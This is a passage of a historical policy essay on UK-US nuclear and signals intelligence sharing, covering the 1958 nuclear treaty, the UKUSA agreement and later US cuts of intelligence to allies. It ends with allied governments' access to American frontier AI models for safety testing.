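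Seven members of Parliament objected that the extension broke both countries' obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the Arms Control Association reported in *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons and commits its members to pursue disarmament. The British government replies that the Mutual Defence Agreement also bans transferring weapons, and that Britain remains committed to negotiating on disarmament. This reply answers the objection about transfers better than the one about disarmament, since the two countries use the agreement to maintain and replace their weapons.

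*The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) suggests that Joe Biden's administration may also have wanted to protect the partnership from a second Trump presidency. Any such protection is limited. The amendment lets the agreement continue indefinitely, but either government can still end the exchange of information, including weapon designs, on one year's notice, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) shows.

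### Why the exchange has lasted

The clearest difference from the wartime partnership is that Congress has authorised American officials to share warhead designs with Britain, and a president who dislikes the arrangement would have to end it openly. But the law only permits sharing, so it cannot explain why successive presidents have wanted to continue.

Sharing may have lasted partly because British work is useful. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) at Aldermaston has valuable expertise in physics and engineering, and that very few people anywhere are qualified to work on some of the problems it studies. Two separate groups of scientists can therefore check each other's ideas. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the exchange benefits both countries. It cites the W93, a proposed American submarine warhead on which it has collaborated with AWE while Britain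 develops its own replacement warhead. These sources all have an interest in defending the programme, and secrecy makes their claims hard to check.

The 1960s provide better evidence. According to a 1987 memo to the British defence secretary, quoted in *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation*, the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters" between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had stopped testing. Frank Panton, a British official who had worked on atomic intelligence in Washington, dated the gap from 1965 to 1971 or 1972. He recalled that presidents approved no new areas of exchange and that some discussions stopped. His dates fit the pause in testing better, because Britain tested weapons in Nevada in 1964 and 1965.

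The exchange shrank during those years even though the law, the treaty, the working groups and the Polaris sale were all in place. How much the Americans shared therefore seems to have depended partly on whether Britain had an active programme. Britain may also have had less to ask for once it had designed its Polaris warhead, so the cut was not necessarily a judgement on the quality of its work. The memo nevertheless presented the cut as a warning that continued exchange was "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility".

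Routine contact and the missile purchases probably helped the partnership survive the gap. Scientists could revive the working groups without negotiating a new treaty, and both navies were operating the same missile. Cancelling a programme in which hundreds of people travel each year and both sides plan decades ahead is also harder than refusing to start one. These effects are harder to demonstrate than the effect of the law, because contact between laboratories may be a result of good relations as much as a cause.

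*The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* argues that the main reason for cooperation today is political: the two governments regard their relationship as stable. That may well be true, but political closeness did not prevent the break in cooperation in 1946. The arrangement after 1958 was more durable and depended less on friendly leaders, because sharing could continue without a new decision from them.

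### Did it last because Britain became dependent?

Critics argue that Britain keeps renewing the agreement because it can no longer manage without it, the kind of dependence Cherwell had warned against in 1941. Holmes, drawing on newly released documents about the 1958 treaty, concludes that the restored relationship favoured the United States and ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent. Chamberlain and colleagues, writing for a group that campaigned for more open debate on nuclear policy, doubted that the collaboration still benefited both countries.

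British officials have worried about this too. They wrote the 1987 memo to find out how easily the Americans could withdraw their help, at a time when Britain was increasingly relying on them for parts of its programme. The officials thought the missile contracts were as secure as Britain could reasonably expect, but they were less confident about the exchange of information.

The government replies that the prime minister alone controls the British deterrent. The Ministry of Defence, in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, calls it "operationally independent" and says that cooperation has greatly reduced its cost. The claim of independence is about who can order a launch, while Holmes and other critics mainly ask whether Britain could design, supply and replace its weapons without American help. Both sides can be right, because Britain could use its existing force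 without American permission and still struggle to maintain it for decades if the United States withdrew.

Dependence gives Britain a strong reason to stay in the agreement, but it does not by itself explain why the United States, which could leave more easily, has also stayed. The cuts of the 1960s show that needing American help did not guarantee that Britain would get it. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that Washington values having a second nuclear power among its allies. The United States also gains influence over a close ally that needs its help, though neither government is likely to say so publicly.

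Nobody has published a figure for what Britain would have to spend without the agreement. Pitt-Rashid said the agreement had certainly saved a lot of money, but he could not put a number on work Britain had never had to do. When Boateng suggested that the United States subsidises Britain's nuclear forces, Pitt-Rashid agreed and said Britain subsidises America's "in return, to some extent". He accepted that Britain gains more overall. Boateng then asked what would happen if a president refused to go on paying, and Pitt-Rashid said that would be a matter for future diplomatic negotiation.

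## Why did signals intelligence sharing survive when nuclear sharing did not?

On 15 February 1946, two committees met in Washington to discuss sharing secrets with Britain. The Combined Policy Committee considered a generous draft agreement on atomic energy, which failed within two months. The State-Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board was preparing to sign an agreement on codebreaking. Its minutes (1946) show that it was waiting only for J. Edgar Hoover to confirm that the FBI would follow the board's rules for handling intercepted messages.

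News of the Soviet spy ring in Canada broke the next day, and Congress began to toughen the bill that became the McMahon Act. British and American codebreakers still signed the UKUSA Agreement on 5 March. Fear of spies alone therefore can't explain why nuclear sharing ended, since the intelligence agreement involved the same ally in the same month.

### Purple for Enigma

Codebreaking cooperation also began with an American refusal. In June 1940, with France beaten, British officials proposed working together on Japanese codes, and the US Navy turned them down, according to Benson's *The Origin of U.S.-British Communications Intelligence Cooperation (1940-41)*. The US Army was keener because it had no means of intercepting German or Italian military signals, which hardly changed until late 1942. In September 1940 General George Strong, on a mission to London, asked Washington whether it would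 exchange everything it knew about German, Italian and Japanese codes. The Navy was willing to swap intercepted messages but not codebreaking methods. Roosevelt approved a full exchange in October.

By then the Army had something valuable to offer, because in late September its codebreakers had solved their first messages in Purple, the machine cipher used by Japan's diplomats, after building a copy of the machine. In January 1941 four junior officers sailed for Britain with Purple equipment for Bletchley Park, the headquarters of the Government Code and Cypher School, which later became GCHQ. In return, and with Churchill's approval, the British told the officers that their codebreakers at Bletchley were reading messages enciphered with Enigma, the cipher machine of the German armed forces.

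The British did not explain to the American visitors how to break Enigma. Benson writes that the visitors could make no notes about Enigma and that the briefing had too little detail for them to repeat the British success. NSA's *The International Agreements* (2021) instead says they could go anywhere and take any notes they liked. Benson's version fits later events better, because from late 1942 the War Department fought for full access to Enigma, in a dispute that O'Reilly's *The Army-British COMINT Agreements of 1943* calls the "ENIGMA crisis".

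Britain had handed over its uranium research in 1940 and 1941 and had little left to bargain with once the Americans overtook it. It kept its Enigma methods to itself for two years longer, probably more from fear of leaks than as a bargaining tactic, so it still had something the Americans wanted in 1943.

Meanwhile the exchange of signals intelligence had become routine. From February 1941 British and American naval codebreakers in Singapore and the Philippines pooled their work on Japanese signals, sending material by radio or on Pan American's flying boats. Bletchley Park and the US Navy in Washington began a regular exchange in June, six months before the United States entered the war.

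### The agreement of May 1943

The War Department and the British codebreakers settled the Enigma dispute on 17 May 1943, three months before Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement. Under their agreement, which the War Department (1943) approved in June, Britain took the main responsibility for German and Italian army and air force codes, and the United States for Japanese ones. Each would tell the other everything about how it found, intercepted and solved these signals.

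American codebreakers would learn to solve Enigma by working on British machines in Britain, while research into new methods of attack went on in Washington. American liaison officers at Bletchley Park could see every decoded message and choose what to send home. The British director made the final decisions about security and about what reached commanders in the field.

Both countries also accepted the same security rules, because any leak could make both lose the source entirely. A commander who learned of a ship from a decrypted message could not attack it until aircraft had also gone to look for it, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it.

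Strong, who by then headed Army intelligence, recommended the agreement partly because it would give Americans the experience they needed to become independent in this field. General Groves wanted the same independence in atomic work and got it by keeping the British out of the plants, whereas the American codebreakers could get it only by working alongside the British.

### What UKUSA required each side to share

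Sir Edward Travis, the head of the British codebreaking service, went to Washington in the autumn of 1945 to arrange for the partnership to continue in peacetime. He had authority to offer "complete (100%)" collaboration, according to minutes of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945), and warned that any exception would create suspicion. Admiral Joseph Redman, who chaired the meeting, replied that the two sides had come with different ideas and that the British could not expect an agreement to share everything.

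They agreed a draft on 1 November. Colonel Patrick Marr-Johnson signed the final agreement for the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB), and General Hoyt Vandenberg signed for its American counterpart. The NSA dates the signing to 5 March, while BBC News' *Details of secret US-UK 'spying pact' released* dates it to 6 March. Both governments published the agreement in June 2010, along with many related papers. The two agencies worked out a revision in 1955 and 1956. That revision, LSIB's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), repeats most of the draft's main clauses almost word for word.

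The draft, Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), made sharing the normal state of affairs. The two sides would exchange the products of six kinds of work:

- collecting signals;
- acquiring foreign code documents and equipment;
- traffic analysis, the study of who is signalling whom;
- breaking codes and ciphers;
- decrypting and translating messages;
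- learning how foreign communications services are organised and equipped.

They would also exchange the methods behind all six, but the rules for withholding methods were looser than the rules for withholding products. A country needed the other's agreement to withhold the results of a piece of work. An American general suggested that notifying the partner should be enough, but the meeting kept the stricter rule because it would force the two sides to settle their differences. A country could withhold a method just by notifying the other, when its "special interests" required it, provided it described what it was withholding well enough to convey its importance. Versions drafted the day before had not required this description.

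By the mid-1950s, the UKUSA signals intelligence agreement required each side to supply its intercepts, finished reports and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request", with some exceptions. Under the 1958 nuclear treaty, the supplying country decides whether its partner needs a piece of weapon design information. An official therefore has to act to reduce sharing under UKUSA, but to increase it under the nuclear treaty.

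The UKUSA agreement covered only "foreign" communications, and the draft's definition of a foreign country excluded the United States, the British Empire and the Commonwealth. The main clauses of the draft and the later revision don't oblige either country to share what it collects about the partners themselves. They also contain no promise not to spy on one another, although Associated Press' *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* describes UKUSA as a deal not to do so.

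Neither country could tell an outsider that the agreement existed. To work with a third country on signals intelligence, each needed the other's consent and had to share the results, though it did not have to reveal exactly how it had obtained them. Each also needed the other's consent to give intercepted information to anyone who would exploit it commercially. A common set of rules, the *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), governed who could see the material.

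Either country could end the UKUSA agreement at any time by giving notice. On paper, this was a much weaker commitment than the Hyde Park note, under which atomic collaboration could end only by joint agreement. But Truman's government stopped honouring the note within a year of the war's end, while the NSA still called UKUSA the foundation of the partnership in 2010.

UKUSA was also easy to update, so presidents and prime ministers did not have to renegotiate it each time the technology changed. The negotiators kept the basic text short and put the working details in appendices. In 1955 the supervising boards let the directors of the NSA and GCHQ change several appendices on their own, within existing policy. When the agencies reviewed the basic agreement the following year, they preferred amending it to negotiating a new one, and changed as little as they could.

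### How two countries became five

In 1945 the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth, were neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. The American board could deal with most of them only through London or with London's approval, but for Canada it only had to ask for London's views first.

The negotiators argued before reaching this compromise. Commodore Thomas Inglis of the US Navy wanted more freedom to deal with the Dominions directly. Harry Hinsley, a British negotiator, explained that Britain wanted a "preferred position" with the Dominions but could not claim to speak for Canada. An American general worried that Canada would play the two larger countries off against each other. Travis thought the lines of authority in Ottawa were too unsettled for new arrangements, so the negotiators kept the existing ones.

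Canada joined the UKUSA agreement in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). These were formal steps in partnerships that went back to the Second World War. Before joining, the three countries had to promise to follow the agreement's rules on secrecy and third parties. Britain also promised not to start similar arrangements with any other Commonwealth country without asking for American views.

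The five members had unequal standing. The revised appendices describe Australia's signals intelligence centre in Melbourne as a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation, with GCHQ in control of technical matters. The NSA decided which of its tasks were suitable for collaboration. Canada's centre, in Ottawa, was purely national. *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time*, a note by the civil liberties group Statewatch, calls Australia, Canada and New Zealand "junior partners" but says they gave the network an important geographical spread.

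Britain gained from this too. It brought its own codebreakers and a network of countries and territories, most of which the Americans could reach only through London for the first decade.

### The two arrangements in 1946

| | Nuclear sharing | Signals intelligence sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Writing a law on atomic energy | Not legislating on the subject |
| Legal basis | Secret agreements between heads of government, which a new law could override | A secret agreement between two intelligence boards, which no law forbade |
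| What Britain could offer | Some skilled scientists and a claim on uranium ore | Skilled codebreakers, listening stations around the world and links to the Dominions |
| Could the United States manage alone? | Yes, apart from ore | Yes, but it would cover less of the world |
| What the secret was for | Making a weapon | Producing a constant supply of intelligence |

Congress had to legislate on atomic energy because the bomb was public knowledge and someone had to take over the factories from the Army. The listening stations needed no such law. In February 1946 the people the American board worked to satisfy were Hoover and Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff. Board members had assured Leahy that they would not exchange diplomatic papers with the British.

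However, secrecy protected an agreement only while nobody was making law on its subject. The Quebec Agreement was just as secret as UKUSA, and Congress overrode it without knowing it existed. Although only a colonel and a general signed UKUSA, it outlasted two agreements that Roosevelt and Churchill had made in person, because no Act of Congress ever conflicted with it.

Congress overlooked the codebreakers, which explains why nobody stopped them but not why American officials wanted to keep sharing intelligence with Britain. Their colleagues on the atomic side had refused to help Britain build plants even before Congress passed any law against it. The two groups acted differently because of what each expected to get from Britain in return.

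By 1946 British scientists could tell the Americans little they didn't already know about making plutonium, but British codebreakers were still supplying material every day. The minutes of 15 February show that the Americans also relied almost entirely on British communications to carry their share across the Atlantic, and that the US Army had no terminal of its own in England. The board disliked this and told its negotiators to insist on an American-controlled link. Money and equipment could end that dependence, but British listening sites were harder to replace, because some radio signals can be picked up only from certain places. The British station in Hong Kong, for example, was reportedly very useful to the NSA during the Vietnam War.

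By then the Americans had had almost three years to gain the experience Strong wanted, so they could probably have broken most codes without British help. They would just have had fewer messages to work on.

Intelligence also goes out of date. Foreign governments change their ciphers, and last month's message may be worthless. If the United States had stopped sharing, it would have lost the next day's British intercepts, so a break would have hurt both sides at once. Plutonium plant designs stay useful for decades. Once Britain had them, it could make its own plutonium whatever happened to the alliance, while the Americans would lose nothing immediate by withholding them. Codebreaking methods are closer to plant designs, because a partner can't unlearn them. The 1945 negotiators gave each country more freedom to withhold methods than products, which suggests that they saw the difference.

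The atomic partnership itself provides a test of this explanation. After August 1946, the United States and Britain kept buying uranium ore together and cooperating on intelligence about the Soviet bomb. Both needed the ore and wanted to know what Moscow was doing. The United States stopped helping Britain with plants and weapons, for which it expected little in return. Usefulness to both sides is therefore a better predictor of what survived than whether the secrets were about nuclear technology or signals. The test isn't perfect, because Congress had left room in the McMahon Act for buying ore abroad.

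The NSA's history says codebreaking cooperation survived because leaders found that it served national interests and because the people doing the work got on well. The agency still depends on the partnership, so its official history probably overstates the second reason. British and American scientists also worked closely at Los Alamos, and their friendships did not prevent the end of nuclear sharing. Good working relations probably helped codebreakers through their quarrels, including a wartime one in which some naval officers on both sides considered ending the cooperation. But those relations would have mattered much less if either government had wanted to stop.

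UKUSA never faced the kind of congressional debate that led to restrictions on nuclear sharing under the Quebec Agreement. If members of Congress had debated UKUSA in the spring of 1946, when a British scientist was accused of spying, they might have restricted it as well.

### Did durability come at the expense of oversight?

Critics object that UKUSA lasted because for decades voters and their representatives had no chance to question it. The BBC reported in 2010 that the two governments had first acknowledged the agreement only a few years earlier.

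The rule on third parties makes the problem worse. Agencies can treat a court or parliamentary committee as an outsider, and then need the foreign supplier's permission to show it shared material. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* calls the rule an obstacle to oversight and accountability. The group, which campaigns against surveillance, also argues that the US government is inconsistent in how it legally classifies intelligence-sharing agreements, and therefore in which ones it publishes.

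There is evidence that the sharing caused harm. After a Senate inquiry in the 1970s, Americans learned that the NSA, working with GCHQ, had intercepted the international communications of prominent opponents of the Vietnam War, including the actress Jane Fonda and the paediatrician Benjamin Spock. The main clauses of UKUSA detail the agencies' obligations to each other but contain no protection for the people whose messages the agencies read.

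Defenders of secrecy can reply that codebreaking works only while its targets don't suspect it. The wartime rules warned that a single careless order could lose a source for good. This is a strong reason to hide which ciphers an agency can read, but a weaker reason to hide that two allies share intelligence, or on what terms. Publishing the agreement in 1946 might have made the Soviet Union more careful, but that danger had faded long before 2010.

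Elected leaders also had some control. Roosevelt approved the first exchange, and Churchill approved telling the Americans about Enigma. This made a few leaders answerable for the decision, but it gave legislatures no way to discover or correct abuses.

Another reply is that secrecy helped the partnership less than its critics suppose. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, Parliament created one in 1994, and the exchange continued under both. The 1958 nuclear treaty has lasted even though it was public from the start and Congress had the power to block it. Secrecy probably mattered most in the first years, when a hostile Congress could have ended the arrangement before it had proved its worth in peacetime. By the time legislators could examine it, the agencies had been working together for about thirty years, and ending the partnership would have done far more harm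 than refusing it in 1946.

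## When has the United States cut intelligence to allies, and what restored it?

The UKUSA Agreement allows either the United States or Britain to leave, and neither has. But the United States has at various times cut off at least some intelligence to Australia, Britain and New Zealand, three of its four Five Eyes partners. In March 2025 it did the same to Ukraine, which is outside the partnership. It restored sharing each time, after gaps ranging from a week to more than twenty years.

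### Soviet spies in Canberra

In the late 1940s Allied codebreakers began reading Soviet diplomatic telegrams, in a secret project called Venona. The Australian magazine Overland describes it as the work of a small group in Washington. Telegrams between Moscow and its embassy in Canberra showed that the Soviet Union had obtained classified British military estimates there.

Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, flew to Canberra to tell Prime Minister Ben Chifley that his external affairs department was leaking, but he couldn't reveal how he knew. According to a timeline in Labour History Canberra's *Venona and the banning of the Communist Party of Australia* (2015), Sillitoe offered vague details of a missing file, Australian officials accounted for their files, and Chifley was unconvinced. Britain had to get American permission to tell Chifley and two of his ministers about Venona.

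The US Defense Department banned the transfer of classified information to Australia on 20 May 1948. The ban was also a problem for Britain, which was developing guided missiles with Australia and had recently asked to share American missile data there. Clement Attlee, quoted in *Redacted NSA Cold War History Released*, a blog post about the NSA's internal history, complained that British reports contained so much American material that he would have to withhold most of them from Australia. He foresaw a "disagreeable dilemma" in which Britain might have to break off defence relations with either the United States or Australia.

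Britain instead helped Australia meet the American objection. MI5 advised on a new counter-espionage service, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), which Chifley founded on 16 March 1949. Britain and Australia also kept their joint signals intelligence centre in Melbourne, which dated from 1947.

ASIO did not satisfy Washington at once. Robert Menzies, the opposition leader, learned of the ban, probably from British sources, and announced that the Americans lacked confidence in Chifley's government. Menzies won the election that December, but full sharing took about five years to return, and he must have been in office for at least two of them. The Americans evidently wanted to see how the new service performed, or took a long time to trust Australia again.

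### Kissinger and Heath, 1973

The quarrel with Britain began over a declaration of principles. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted it to link Western Europe's trade relations with the United States to the region's defence. Edward Heath, who had taken Britain into the European Economic Community in January 1973, decided to negotiate jointly with the other members and to show them the records of his talks with the Americans. Kissinger thought Britain had broken a promise to draft the declaration with him.

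According to *A strained partnership?* (Robb, 2013), Kissinger told Nixon in August that he was cutting Britain off from special intelligence. "No more special relations," Nixon agreed. The administration also put pressure on Britain's nuclear programme. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, kept postponing a meeting about upgrading the Polaris missiles, saying that his briefing papers weren't finished.

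GCHQ's new director, Bill Bonsall, flew to Washington "amid panic in London", according to Air Mail's *The Real Special Relationship*. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee met four times in August and September to discuss the American action. Heath dropped his plan to share the records and went back to bilateral talks, and a British diplomat began briefing the Americans on what the EEC was discussing. But Britain still rejected Kissinger's link between trade and defence.

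The two governments fell out again in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Heath wanted to stay neutral to protect Britain's oil supplies, and he would not approve American reconnaissance flights from British bases in Cyprus. Historians at the University of Warwick place the dispute over spy flights as late as the summer of 1974. Heath also publicly criticised Nixon for putting American nuclear forces on alert. Kissinger suspended intelligence cooperation a second time, and then a third in late November, after Britain backed an EEC statement on the Middle East that he thought would undermine his negotiations.

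Before the third suspension, Kissinger commissioned a paper on ways to punish Britain. It advised against lasting punishment because that would damage American interests, and he settled for a short one. The State Department had already sent him *Possible Pressure Points on the U.K.*, a list of sixteen measures with a covering note by Springsteen. The list began with a formal complaint to the British ambassador and included backing Spain over Gibraltar and cancelling the exchange of nuclear information. The last and most severe measure was ending all intelligence exchange, which officials expected would end all defence cooperation with Britain. Springsteen warned that harsh measures were more likely to provoke retaliation than to change British policy.

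Defence cooperation did not end in 1973, which suggests that Kissinger's orders covered only part of the exchange or that the agencies did not fully obey them. Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis* reports that the CIA and NSA largely ignored him, which supports the second explanation. Robb treats the suspensions as real and thinks the first one worked. The two accounts can be reconciled, because an order that the agencies carried out half-heartedly could still have frightened Heath into concessions, especially since he depended on American help with Polaris and couldn't know how far Kissinger would go.

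Kissinger threatened to withhold both intelligence and nuclear cooperation during the political quarrels of those years, and he got some of what he wanted. *Kissinger and the Diplomacy of Coercive Linkage in the “Special Relationship”* notes that historians have often thought both kinds of cooperation carried on regardless of the quarrels. The codebreakers did keep working, but that view understates the effect of his threats.

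None of the three suspensions can have lasted very long. The first must have ended by late October, when Kissinger ordered another. On 17 January 1974 Nixon approved American help with the Polaris upgrade, according to the State Department's *United Kingdom, 1973–1976*. By then Heath was moving towards the American position on how oil-importing countries should respond to the Arab embargo. Kissinger also pressured the Europeans in that dispute, threatening to outbid them for oil and withdraw American military protection, but he left intelligence and nuclear cooperation with Britain alone.

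### New Zealand's nuclear ban

New Zealand had dealt directly with the NSA for only a few years when it fell out with Washington. It had created its own signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), in 1977. The American director of central intelligence approved a direct partnership with the NSA in March 1980, according to Station HYPO's *Six Decades of Second Party Relations* (2025).

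In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government under David Lange that had promised to keep out nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed ships. The US Navy never confirmed or denied whether a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. In February 1985 the Navy proposed a visit by the USS Buchanan, an ageing destroyer that probably had none, and Lange's government refused.

Within days, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*, Washington cut its "visible" intelligence and military ties with New Zealand. Lange said the Americans had told him of a "drastic scaling down". Time's *A Rise in the Temperature* lists the cuts as joint exercises, training for New Zealand officers and some intelligence sharing. Lange feared that New Zealand would find it harder to monitor the South Pacific.

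American officials worried more about other allies copying New Zealand than about its small navy. According to a 1985 document quoted in Newshub's *CIA documents* (2017), they feared that the ban would encourage the Soviet Union to "promote disunity" in the West. According to the same document, the cuts would last until New Zealand changed its policy. In August 1986 the United States also suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, their treaty with Australia, "pending adequate corrective measures", according to the newspaper report *U.S. suspends treaty tie*. New Zealand made the ban law the following year.

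Less visible ties seem to have survived. *Chapter One* of *Secret Power*, the journalist Nicky Hager's book on the GCSB, describes an NSA employee who worked inside the GCSB in 1984, in an office next to the director's. The United States paid his salary, and Hager writes that Lange never learned who the man worked for. Hager argues that the GCSB became more closely integrated with its partners after 1985, despite what politicians were saying. He relied heavily on unnamed staff, but the agency did expand in those years, and in 1989 it opened a station to intercept satellite communications.

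The public relationship improved slowly. In 2005 DefenceTalk carried a report of a joint exercise whose significance New Zealand's defence minister declined to discuss. According to an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later released, the two countries fully restored intelligence cooperation in August 2009 and agreed not to acknowledge it publicly. New Zealand had kept its ban, which is still in force. But by 2009 the Soviet Union no longer existed and New Zealand had sent troops to Afghanistan, so the United States had less reason to punish it and more reason to work with it.

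### A week without intelligence for Ukraine

Ukraine had relied on American intelligence since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. On 28 February 2025 Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed on 5 March that the United States had paused intelligence sharing. It lifted the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

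American officials gave different accounts of how much they had withheld. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said Ukraine had never lost the intelligence it needed to defend itself, which would mean the cut mainly affected Ukrainian attacks on Russian targets. British newspapers reported that Washington had also forbidden Britain to pass American intelligence to Ukraine. If so, Britain was in a similar position to the one Attlee faced in 1948, because an ally whose reports draw on American material can't freely share them with a country that Washington has cut off.

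American intelligence sharing with Ukraine had "rebounded to full strength" by August 2026, according to Livingstone's *‘Everybody loves a winner’* (2026). The recovery came as Ukrainian strikes were damaging Russia's oil industry, and the article's title suggests that success made Ukraine a more attractive partner. Two months later, Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) still pointed to the March 2025 pause as proof that Washington could cut off the intelligence.

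### Britain withholds intelligence

Britain has also reportedly withheld intelligence from the United States. For years it had helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean, where Britain has several territories. The Coast Guard would stop the boats and arrest the crews. In September 2025 American forces began attacking such boats instead, killing the people on board.

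That November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on the boats more than a month earlier because it believed the attacks were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false. The British government declined to comment on intelligence matters but said the United States remained its closest security partner.

If CNN was right, the cut covered only one kind of intelligence, in one region, for one use, and there was no sign that the wider exchange suffered. Britain wanted to avoid legal responsibility for killings, not to extract a concession. The Americans could carry on without its help, and Rubio insisted that nothing had impeded their operations.

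### Allied doubts in 2026

The Five Eyes were still sharing intelligence in 2026, but allies were less sure they could count on it. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes America's partners as reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards greater autonomy. In October 2025, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services had told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with Washington.

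Britain is also reassessing its reliance on American intelligence. Blaise Metreweli, who became head of MI6 in 2025, has been travelling in search of new partners so that Britain depends less on what the Americans collect, according to *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026), from the French newsletter Intelligence Online. The newsletter also reports that the government is questioning how far its military intelligence relies on American data, which *Louise Sandher-Jones face à la dépendance du renseignement militaire britannique* (2026) calls Britain's greatest strategic dilemma since 1945. That is a strong claim, given that Britain lost American nuclear cooperation in 1946. Seeking more partners also doesn't mean that Britain is leaving its existing ones.

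Bohdanets (2026), in *Can Europe Fill the Gap?*, argues that European countries could replace much of the intercepted communications and satellite imagery that Ukraine gets from the United States if they coordinate. European countries have no substitute for the American satellites that detect missile launches. Ukraine does much of its own analysis, so it would need European help mainly with collecting intelligence.

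Within the US government, intelligence sharing with Congress and between federal agencies slowed during Trump's second term and sometimes stopped, according to *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). The CIA quit co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views. These disruptions did not cut off any ally, but they could affect allies indirectly if American assessments become less complete.

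### What decided how long a cut lasted

| Partner | Dispute | Length of the cut | Before sharing resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1948 | Soviet espionage | About five years | Australia founded ASIO and changed its government |
| Britain, 1973 | Europe and the Middle East | Three short suspensions | Britain made some concessions, and Kissinger's advisers warned of the cost to the United States |
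| New Zealand, 1985 | Ban on nuclear ships | About 24 years for full sharing | Relations thawed, but New Zealand kept the ban |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Peace talks with Russia | About a week | Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal |

The shortest and longest cuts were both over policy, so leaks did not always take longer to repair than policy disputes. Ukraine gave Washington what it wanted and got US intelligence back the same day, while New Zealand refused and waited a generation. Australia cooperated fully once Chifley was convinced there had been a leak, but it still waited years, probably because it couldn't prove that it had no more spies, whereas a government can reverse a policy quickly.

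How much the Americans needed the partner also seems to have mattered. Donald Maclean and other Soviet agents did at least as much damage in Britain as the spies in Canberra did in Australia, yet Washington never imposed a similar ban on Britain. In 1948 Australia had little intelligence that the Americans would miss, whereas Kissinger's advisers told him that a long break with Britain would hurt the United States. This explanation is tentative because there are so few cases, and it fits New Zealand less well if the GCSB was as useful to the NSA as Hager claims.

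Most of the cuts were partial. Britain kept working with Australia, and the Americans admitted to withholding only "some" intelligence from New Zealand. In the British and New Zealand cases, the evidence that agencies kept cooperating while their leaders quarrelled is worth taking seriously. But much of it comes from journalists and former insiders, who may like the idea that professionals quietly ignored the politicians. The pattern doesn't apply to Australia, where the defence establishment itself imposed the ban.

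Secrecy makes these cuts hard to measure. The known ones may have been milder than they looked, and there may have been others that nobody has reported. Governments that want to send a message have a reason to publicise a cut and keep quiet about what continues, as Washington may have done with New Zealand. They may also hide a cut from everyone except the ally concerned. The public learned of Kissinger's orders only decades later, and the State Department still withholds the whole of a top secret telegram that its London embassy sent in 1973, including its subject. Historians are only now seeing some of the agencies' own accounts. *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) drew on a draft history by the GCSB's first director.

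The executive branch made and reversed all these cuts without a vote in Congress, and it restricted allied access to AI models in 2026 without one. Because no vote was needed, the cuts were easy to impose and much easier to undo than the McMahon Act.

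## What access have allied governments had to American frontier AI since 2023?

Allied access to American frontier AI has depended on the goodwill of the companies that develop it and, in 2026, of the White House. Britain has had the most access. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many leading models before release, but no law or treaty obliges anyone to supply them. In 2026 the US government interrupted allied access twice, in June for every foreign user and in September for AISI's testers.

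### Voluntary testing and the 2024 memorandum

Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta first agreed to let AISI review their latest models around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By the summer of 2026, AISI had agreements to test unreleased models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in an interview around the start of August that AISI saw almost every frontier model before release, Sandle reported for Reuters.

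The companies also let AISI do things that ordinary customers can't. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily had AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test and strengthen their safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5 in 2026 on a version without the cyber safeguards built into Anthropic's general releases.

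AISI can't demand any of this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Parliament would have to legislate to give it that power. Narayan said the government would consider regulation if it later seemed useful. A British law could penalise a company for refusing to share a model, but it could not override an American order forbidding the company to share it.

The two governments also made an agreement of their own. On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety in Washington. Press reports at the time described it as modelled on the partnership between GCHQ and the NSA. The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), mentions neither agency. Under the memorandum, the British and American institutes "intend" to:

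- develop a shared approach to evaluating models;
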